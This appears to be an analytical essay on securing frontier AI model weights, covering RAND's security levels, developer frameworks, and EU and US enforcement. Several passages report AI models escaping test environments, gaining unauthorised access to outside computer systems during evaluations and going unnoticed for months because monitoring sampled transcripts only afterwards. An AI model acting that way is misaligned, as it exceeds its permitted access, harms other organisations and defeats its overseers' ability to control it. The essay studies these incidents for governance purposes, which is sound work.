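RAND estimates that the weights of frontier models take up terabytes. If the hardware limited outgoing data to 100 kilobytes a second, copying one terabyte would take about 116 days, and a thief would have to stay undetected throughout. The same connection could carry roughly 16,000 words of answers every second, so ordinary users might not notice the limit.

RAND presents its lists of measures as guidance, not a complete standard. Its experts agreed less about state-backed attackers, whose most advanced operations rarely become public, than about weaker ones. The security levels cover only theft. They exclude poisoned training data and prompt injection that does not lead to code execution, so a company could reach SL5 and still sell a model with a backdoor.

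RAND has since extended the scale, applying five matching levels to the techniques and know-how behind AI progress, which are harder to protect because they exist in conversations and employees' heads as well as in files. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, labelled a first revision, turns the highest level into requirements for AI data centres.

A company could pass all three White House indicators and still fall short of SL2 if its researchers kept copies of the weights on their laptops and its documents did not mention those copies. This is plausible, because the speaker in *Security*, a talk on the FAR.AI website about protecting data centres and weights, reported that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own machines. The speaker expected companies to confine weights increasingly to data centres. This is one person's account, and the speaker named no company.

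### What developers now publish

Developers have written much more about risk since Wang and colleagues stopped collecting documents. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, which describe how a company plans to manage risks as its models become more capable. The count does not show whether the companies followed these plans. Bengio and colleagues add that most such efforts remain voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to require some practices.

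RAND found in 2024 that AI developers' voluntary frameworks often defined safety levels by the attackers a model should withstand, but had not yet set out concrete security measures. RAND offered its own security levels as a rough blueprint. If developers adopted them, outsiders could compare companies on a common scale, which is hard to do when each company defines its own levels.

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and rewrote it in February 2026. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals in four areas, including security, which Anthropic defines as preventing the theft, sabotage or manipulation of its models. This is broader than RAND's concern with theft. Outsiders can check a developer against its public goals, but a developer that can rewrite its own policy can also change the standard it is checked against. Wang and colleagues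 instead scored companies against a fixed text from the White House, which the companies could not change.

#### Anthropic's account of its security work

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, describes a company-wide effort to strengthen the company's defences, which its security team began in early April. The team had concluded that the new Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and that the company's use of autonomous agents had outgrown its methods for controlling access. About 150 product engineers moved to work on security, reliability and privacy. Product teams paused most new features, and each had to meet set criteria before returning to its earlier work. Most had done so by early summer.

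Anthropic does not claim a RAND level in this account. Several of its changes resemble measures RAND recommends, but an outsider would need more information to assign them a level.

| Anthropic's change | Closest measure in RAND's levels | What an auditor would still need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer people and automated accounts have standing access to systems that hold weights | Strict control of access to weights (SL3) | How many still have access, and whether any of them can act alone |
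| Computing clusters block outgoing traffic by default | Reduced communication from weight storage (SL4) | What the exceptions are, and whether an administrator can switch off the block |
| Internal services check one another's identity | "Zero trust" architecture (SL1 to SL4, with stricter requirements at each level) | Which requirements the system meets |
| Anthropic can observe more of what happens on individual machines | Automatic detection of unusual activity (SL3) | How quickly staff would notice and stop a theft |

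The first change is the kind of evidence that Anthropic's documents lacked in 2024, when the company failed the indicator on limiting access. Anthropic would probably have a better chance of passing now. But the description includes no numbers, so the change could be a fall from 1,000 accounts to 900 or to 20.

Anthropic also describes having to guard now against its own models breaking out of its systems, as well as against thieves. RAND's table of attackers does not clearly cover this threat. Like the agents at OpenAI, the models would start with an insider's access and might find unknown software flaws. RAND's advice for SL3 suits this combination, since RAND advises companies to assume that attackers have unexpected access or abilities and to use more than one layer of defence.

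#### A critic's reading

The April effort did not cover tests that other organisations ran on Anthropic's models. On 30 July, Anthropic reported that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during such tests. The models were supposed to have no internet access, but a mistake in an outside company's set-up gave them access. Anthropic describes the incidents as a failure of operational security, along with two problems in the models' behaviour, and says the security of its internal systems played no part.

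The office of US Representative Casar gave a harsher assessment in a published letter, noting that the earliest incident happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and Casar's office saw no sign that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

As Anthropic argues, nobody had to defeat its internal defences, but the company still failed to notice what its models were doing. It admits that it had generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts, after the tests had finished. It has since introduced monitoring that can stop a running test, and asks outside testers to follow similar practices. An auditor who had studied only the company's internal network in June might have given it good marks and missed the incidents.

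### What inside access can add

A developer's documents can describe a safeguard accurately and still omit where it does not operate. In May 2025, Anthropic first released models with filters meant to stop them from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not cover its contractors' conversations until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed the gap in a risk report in August 2026. An auditor reviewing its public documents in December 2025 would have found the safeguard and probably passed it.

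The case also shows the value of requiring companies to report what they have done, as Wang and colleagues recommend. A review of how the system operated revealed the gap, which a list of policies would not have done. But readers still depended on the company to find and publish it.

Outside investigators with internal access can reduce this dependence. METR's review of the Hugging Face intrusion, for example, relied on internal transcripts unavailable to an audit of public documents. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that OpenAI had already published that review while Anthropic was still planning one with METR. But METR was investigating the agents' behaviour, so its findings do not establish how well OpenAI protects its model weights from theft.

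Anthropic has also given the UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, CAISI, inside access to test its safeguards, and credits them with making its systems materially more secure. This is better evidence than a policy document because people outside the company looked for weaknesses and Anthropic then made changes. However, the claim of improvement comes from Anthropic itself and covers only the safeguards the institutes examined.

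Access does not guarantee that an auditor will find a problem. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release checks did not show how badly its models might behave, even though its staff could examine the models in ways that outsiders cannot. It has since added tests for the behaviour that led to the incidents, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. Auditors who check the security of model weights face the same difficulty, because a test for stolen passwords will not reveal an employee who is authorised to copy the weights.

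Giving auditors inside access could solve much of the secrecy problem if they published their conclusions and kept the details private. For example, an auditor could report that a developer's defences met SL3 on RAND's scale, and state which parts of the company the audit covered and when it took place. Customers could then compare that developer with others, and a thief would not learn who had access to the weights.

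## Legal duties and the record of enforcement

A regulator with legal powers can inspect an AI developer without the permission that an outside auditor usually needs, and a court can order a company to change how it works. Authorities in Europe and the United States began using such powers over AI security in the second half of 2026.

### How a voluntary framework gains force

Lawmakers can refer to a voluntary framework in a statute or copy its contents. Under Texas's Responsible AI Governance Act, in force since January 2026, a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review has a defence if it substantially complies with NIST's risk-management profile for generative AI or another recognised framework. California's SB 53 is closer to copying. It obliges large developers to publish safety frameworks, as some had done voluntarily since 2023, and to follow them.

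Buyers and insurers can make a framework a condition of their contracts and policies. The US Defense Department has long required many contractors to meet a NIST security standard. The AI Standards Hub, a British initiative, suggests that organisations refer to EN 304 223 in procurement and supplier requirements, but no buyer or insurer was known to have required the standard by December 2026.

A certifier can check whether a company follows a framework. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that an outside certifier had found that it conformed to ISO/IEC 42001. The certificate covers how the company manages AI, so it is weak evidence of whether a thief could copy its model weights.

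A regulator can treat a broken public promise as deception. In 2020 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Zoom of claiming stronger encryption for its video calls than it provided. Zoom settled and agreed to run a security programme that outsiders would assess. The FTC relied on the general rule against misleading customers, so it did not need a law on video-call encryption.

### What the laws require

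The main AI laws with security duties differ most in who checks and how much a company can lose.

| Law | Who must comply | Main security duty | Who checks | Maximum penalty | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk systems | Protect the system against attacks, including poisoning and evasion | Usually the provider itself, though national authorities can investigate | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
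| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Protect the model and its physical infrastructure, test it and report serious incidents | The European Commission's AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Mainly frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a framework that covers the protection of unreleased weights | The state attorney general can sue | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
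| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a similar framework, and report safety incidents within 72 hours | A state office oversees developers, and the attorney general can sue | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | 1 January 2027 |

For a company with annual sales of $20 billion, the maximum European fine would be $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for a single violation. The gap narrows if a company commits many violations, but SB 53's fines alone seem unlikely to deter a large developer.

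#### High-risk systems in Europe

Article 15 of the AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity. It lists poisoned data, tampered pre-trained components, attacks on confidentiality and evasion; EN 304 223 does not name evasion. Providers must address these threats "where appropriate", so the extent of their duty is open to dispute. Technical standards are meant to make it clearer, and a company that follows a harmonised standard will be presumed to meet the matching requirement. EN 304 223 is a European Standard but is not harmonised under the AI Act.

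Lawmakers delayed the rules partly because those harmonised standards were late, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The rules now apply from December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. A system already on the market when its date arrives generally falls under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. A hospital could therefore keep using an older diagnostic system that its maker never had to protect under Article 15.

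The Act's rules for high-risk uses probably don't cover the insurer in the running example either, even though the fraud ring can poison its classifier's training data. The list of those uses includes risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, but the classifier looks for fraud in household claims.

#### The most capable models in Europe

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. The developer's duties under Article 55, as summarised in Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), then include adversarial testing, reducing risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting both the model and the buildings and machines that hold it. Publishing the model's weights does not exempt a developer from these duties.

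A voluntary code of practice, published on 10 July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed. The code's chapter on safety and security asks each signatory to specify which attackers its defences should stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders, which in effect means writing down the attacker part of a threat model. A company that doesn't sign still has to satisfy Article 55 by some other means.

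#### The American state laws

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, including later rounds of training. This is ten times the European threshold. A large developer must describe how it protects unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders. The law sets no minimum level of protection, but it forbids materially false or misleading statements about whether the developer follows its framework, so a company lowers its legal risk by promising only what it can deliver.

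The duty to report incidents under SB 53 has a large gap on theft. Stolen weights count as a "critical safety incident" only if the theft leads to death or bodily injury, so a thief who copied a model and used it without injuring anyone would not trigger a report under that heading. Under the European code, by contrast, signatories should report serious security breaches, including the copying of weights, within five days.

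New York modelled the final version of its RAISE Act closely on California's law. Illinois' SB 315 goes further than either. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal commentary, notes that the Illinois law covers a model's development as well as its release and provides for annual audits by outsiders. These auditors could check whether a developer had followed its framework, which others can't do just by reading it.

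### Europe's first requests for information

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and began by sending letters. It can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the European market and fine its provider (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the letters to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which must be too late, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported them on 26 August.

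The Commission sent two sets of letters, which some news coverage treated as one. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright and training data. The Commission did not disclose how many received questions about security, confirming only that they included some developers of the most advanced models.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent "humans or AI" from stealing a model. The Commission also asked how much access outside evaluators get and how developers monitor models after release. These questions overlap with the White House indicators on model weights that most companies failed. But a company can answer the Commission in confidence, so the excuse that disclosure would help attackers is much weaker.

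The letters were titled "Simple request for information", and such a request implies no finding of wrongdoing. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a further request and then fine it for not answering. The Commission can also go on to test a model itself.

#### Do the rules reach a model under test?

In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, in which their models had attacked other organisations during tests. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the Commission planned formal proceedings against both companies, possibly within weeks. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

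A formal case would face the question of whether the Act covers one of the OpenAI models behind the Hugging Face intrusion, which was never meant for release. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. A Commission official said in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* that the rules do not apply during testing, but start to apply if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market.

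On this reading, a developer would have no duty under the Act to secure a test until the test had gone wrong, when precautions would be too late. Bloomberg's sources mentioned another argument, that the incidents might show a failure to assess risks during internal research. That duty would apply early enough that it could prevent an incident, though a court would have to reconcile it with the exemption for research. No court has yet ruled on either argument.

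### American investigators and the California lawsuit

The FTC opened its inquiry under the same general powers it had used against Zoom. A senior official confirmed on 30 September that the agency was looking into unfair or deceptive acts by AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). On 14 October the FTC sent both companies legal demands, each more than 50 pages long, for documents.

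Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reports that the demands covered security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing material. These materials would let investigators compare what a company told its customers with what its staff knew. Wang and colleagues had access only to what companies chose to publish when they conducted their audit.

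California moved faster. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, began a formal investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion, and the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI at the end of September. Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he also accused the company of stonewalling his investigators.

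The complaint's two main claims are that OpenAI created a public nuisance by testing powerful models without adequate security, and that it broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids deceptive business practices, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested models under strict controls and constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

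OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major laboratory had identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published. The complaint about unequal treatment is fair, since Anthropic's models had also broken into other organisations' systems, but it is a weak defence to a charge of deception, which depends on what OpenAI itself promised. The published reports raise a problem for regulators, because they supplied much of what the public knows about the warning signs in May and June, and companies may publish less if being candid leads to a lawsuit.

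The deception argument has a similar side effect, because a company can avoid breaking public promises by making fewer or vaguer ones. SB 53 partly prevents this by requiring large developers to publish a framework. The nuisance argument doesn't depend on promises, but California would have to persuade a court that badly secured tests endanger the public in the way the law requires.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing models without risk assessments it had committed to publish, including for loss of control. No authority had upheld the allegation.

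At least eight states have also sued OpenAI over harm that its chatbot allegedly caused to users, including children, but those lawsuits do not concern security. None of the cases over the summer's security incidents had produced a fine, a court order or a settlement by early December 2026.

### An accord that binds "morally"

On 29 September, the day before the FTC confirmed its inquiry, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House in which they agreed to have internal controls and outside auditors. House Speaker Mike Johnson described the commitments as voluntary. When a reporter asked whether they were binding, President Trump said they were "morally" binding.

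The accord gives nobody the power to fine a signatory that never appoints an auditor, or to inspect its controls. By contrast, the European Commission can act under Article 55 if the same company leaves its weights badly protected, and California can sue if it ignores its own published framework. The accord's promise of outside auditors is broader than anything in SB 53, but breaching SB 53 carries heavier consequences.

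The accord could still gain some force through the rules on deception. If a signatory advertised that independent auditors had approved its security when they hadn't, the FTC could treat the claim as it treated Zoom's. A general statement of principles would be much harder to use because it is hard to prove that a company broke it.

In October the administration went further when its new Super Intelligence Force, co-chaired by the head of the FTC, announced that every AI company must report and remedy incidents immediately. Curi calls this an industry-wide mandate. The mandate's practical value depends on whether any agency can punish a company that fails to report incidents, as some did for months before the summer's disclosures.

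### Checking conformity with EN 304 223

ETSI refers readers of the new European Standard EN 304 223 to a companion specification, TS 104 216, for guidance on evaluating AI systems against the standard. WiredGov reported in January 2026 that TS 104 216 was still in development, so companies could claim to conform to the standard before ETSI had settled how to test the claim. EN 304 223 also lists TS 104 216 only as an informative reference, so companies do not have to follow it to conform.

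Any assessment has to turn the standard's provisions into yes-or-no questions. Some are easy to answer, such as whether a developer publishes hashes of its model files and whether a recalculated hash matches. But to decide whether the insurer's classifier can "withstand" adversarial attacks, the assessor first has to choose what kind of attacker to assume, how many attempts to allow and what rate of successful attacks counts as failure. Two competent assessors could choose differently and reach opposite conclusions.

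The choice of assessor also matters. If the insurer assesses itself, nobody involved has a reason to doubt its account. A large customer would have a reason to doubt it. An outside firm that depends on the insurer for repeat business has a reason to be lenient.

A verdict also goes out of date each time the insurer retrains its classifier. ETSI (2026) has published a separate specification, TS 104 008, for continuous, automated assessment of systems that change in this way. Software could confirm after each round of training that the assistant still has no access to other customers' policies. It would be hard to automate a check on whether the claims handlers who sampled paid claims had investigated them properly or just ticked them off.

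### What the Defense Department learned about self-assessment

US defence contractors provide a longer record of what happens when companies assess their own security. Since the end of 2017, contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified information have had to meet the 110 requirements of NIST's SP 800-171, a general security standard. For years the Department of Defense largely relied on their assurances that they complied. From late 2020 it asked many of them to submit a score, which starts at 110 and loses one, three or five points for each unmet requirement, to a minimum of −203.

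One contractor, MORSECORP, gave itself a score of 104 in January 2021. Its own consultant told it in July 2022 that the true score was −142, but the company did not correct its entry until June 2023, after a government subpoena. MORSECORP paid $4.6 million to settle the resulting claims, the US Justice Department announced in 2025. A single case can't show how common such errors were, but it shows that a self-reported score can differ widely from a checked one, even with a numbered list of requirements and a penalty for false claims.

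The department has since introduced the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification. Contractors with the least sensitive information still assess themselves every year. Many of the others need an outside assessor every three years, and government staff assess those facing the most capable attackers. The rules started to appear in contracts in November 2025, and many contracts are due to require outside certificates a year later.

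AI security lacks several things that made this possible. The Defense Department's suppliers depend on its business, and it had a fixed scoring method and trained assessors. Its requirements are fairly concrete, such as a second step at sign-in. An assessor can confirm that in an afternoon, but checking a list of settings would not show that nobody had poisoned the insurer's claims data. The comparison is a good reason to check the conventional half of AI security now, while methods for testing the rest improve.

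### Did companies ignore Article 72 in 77% of incidents?

One study suggests that providers often fail their duty under Article 72 of the AI Act to monitor how high-risk systems perform after they are sold. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, examined 480 incidents from the AI Incident Database, dated 2020 to 2026, and found no evidence of the required monitoring in 370 of them (77.1%).

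The study filtered 1,365 records by date and relevance, excluding malicious misuse, scams and impersonation, so the sample provides little evidence about attackers. A program then searched news reports and database entries for words suggesting actions such as monitoring, a recall or a disclosure, and graded each incident against nine provisions of the AI Act, NIST's risk-management framework and European data-protection law.

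#### The duty had not started

Article 72 did not apply to any of the incidents, although the percentage implies that it did. The EU adopted the AI Act only in June 2024, four years into the period studied. Article 72 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk were originally due to start in August 2026 and now start in December 2027. Many of the incidents also happened outside Europe or involved systems that will never count as high-risk.

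Mumtaz and colleagues state that they were not making legal judgements and assessed a provision only where it applied. Yet they calculated the 77.1% from all 480 incidents and repeatedly call it non-compliance. More accurately, the figure means that reports of 370 incidents contained no sign of a practice that the law will later require of some companies.

#### What silence in a news report proves

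Only 9.4% of the incidents had evidence of monitoring. Like the developers' scores for weight security, that figure depends on both what companies did and how much became public. The true rate would be 9.4% if reports always mentioned monitoring where it existed, but 94% if they mentioned it one time in ten. A journalist writing about a wrongful arrest has little reason to describe the supplier's performance dashboard, so the low figure may mostly reflect what reporters leave out, but the study provides no way to estimate this.

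Mumtaz and colleagues also treated missing evidence differently across laws. For data-protection law, they classified 92.2% of the relevant incidents as "insufficient evidence" and only 4.1% as non-compliant. For monitoring under the AI Act, they mostly counted missing evidence as non-compliance. The contrast between 77.1% and 4.1% may therefore come largely from how they graded missing evidence. They left comparing the program's grades with those of legal experts to future research.

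Mumtaz and colleagues found at least partial compliance with Article 72 in 87.5% of the 24 incidents that companies detected through their own monitoring, against 5.3% of those that outsiders detected. This seventeenfold difference is largely a result of how compliance was measured. The program used the method of detection as one of its indicators of monitoring, so an incident that a company found by monitoring was almost certain to count as evidence that the company monitored. Mumtaz and colleagues treat the difference as a sign that internal monitoring may improve compliance, but warn that the 24 companies may simply have been better run.

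A missing document is much stronger evidence when the law requires a company to publish it. The Commission could identify AI companies that had not published a summary of their training data by checking whether one was available, and it wrote to them. A large developer covered by SB 53 violates the law if it has no safety framework on its website. To check duties that a company carries out in private, such as restricting who can copy its weights, an authority has to ask for the records or inspect the systems.
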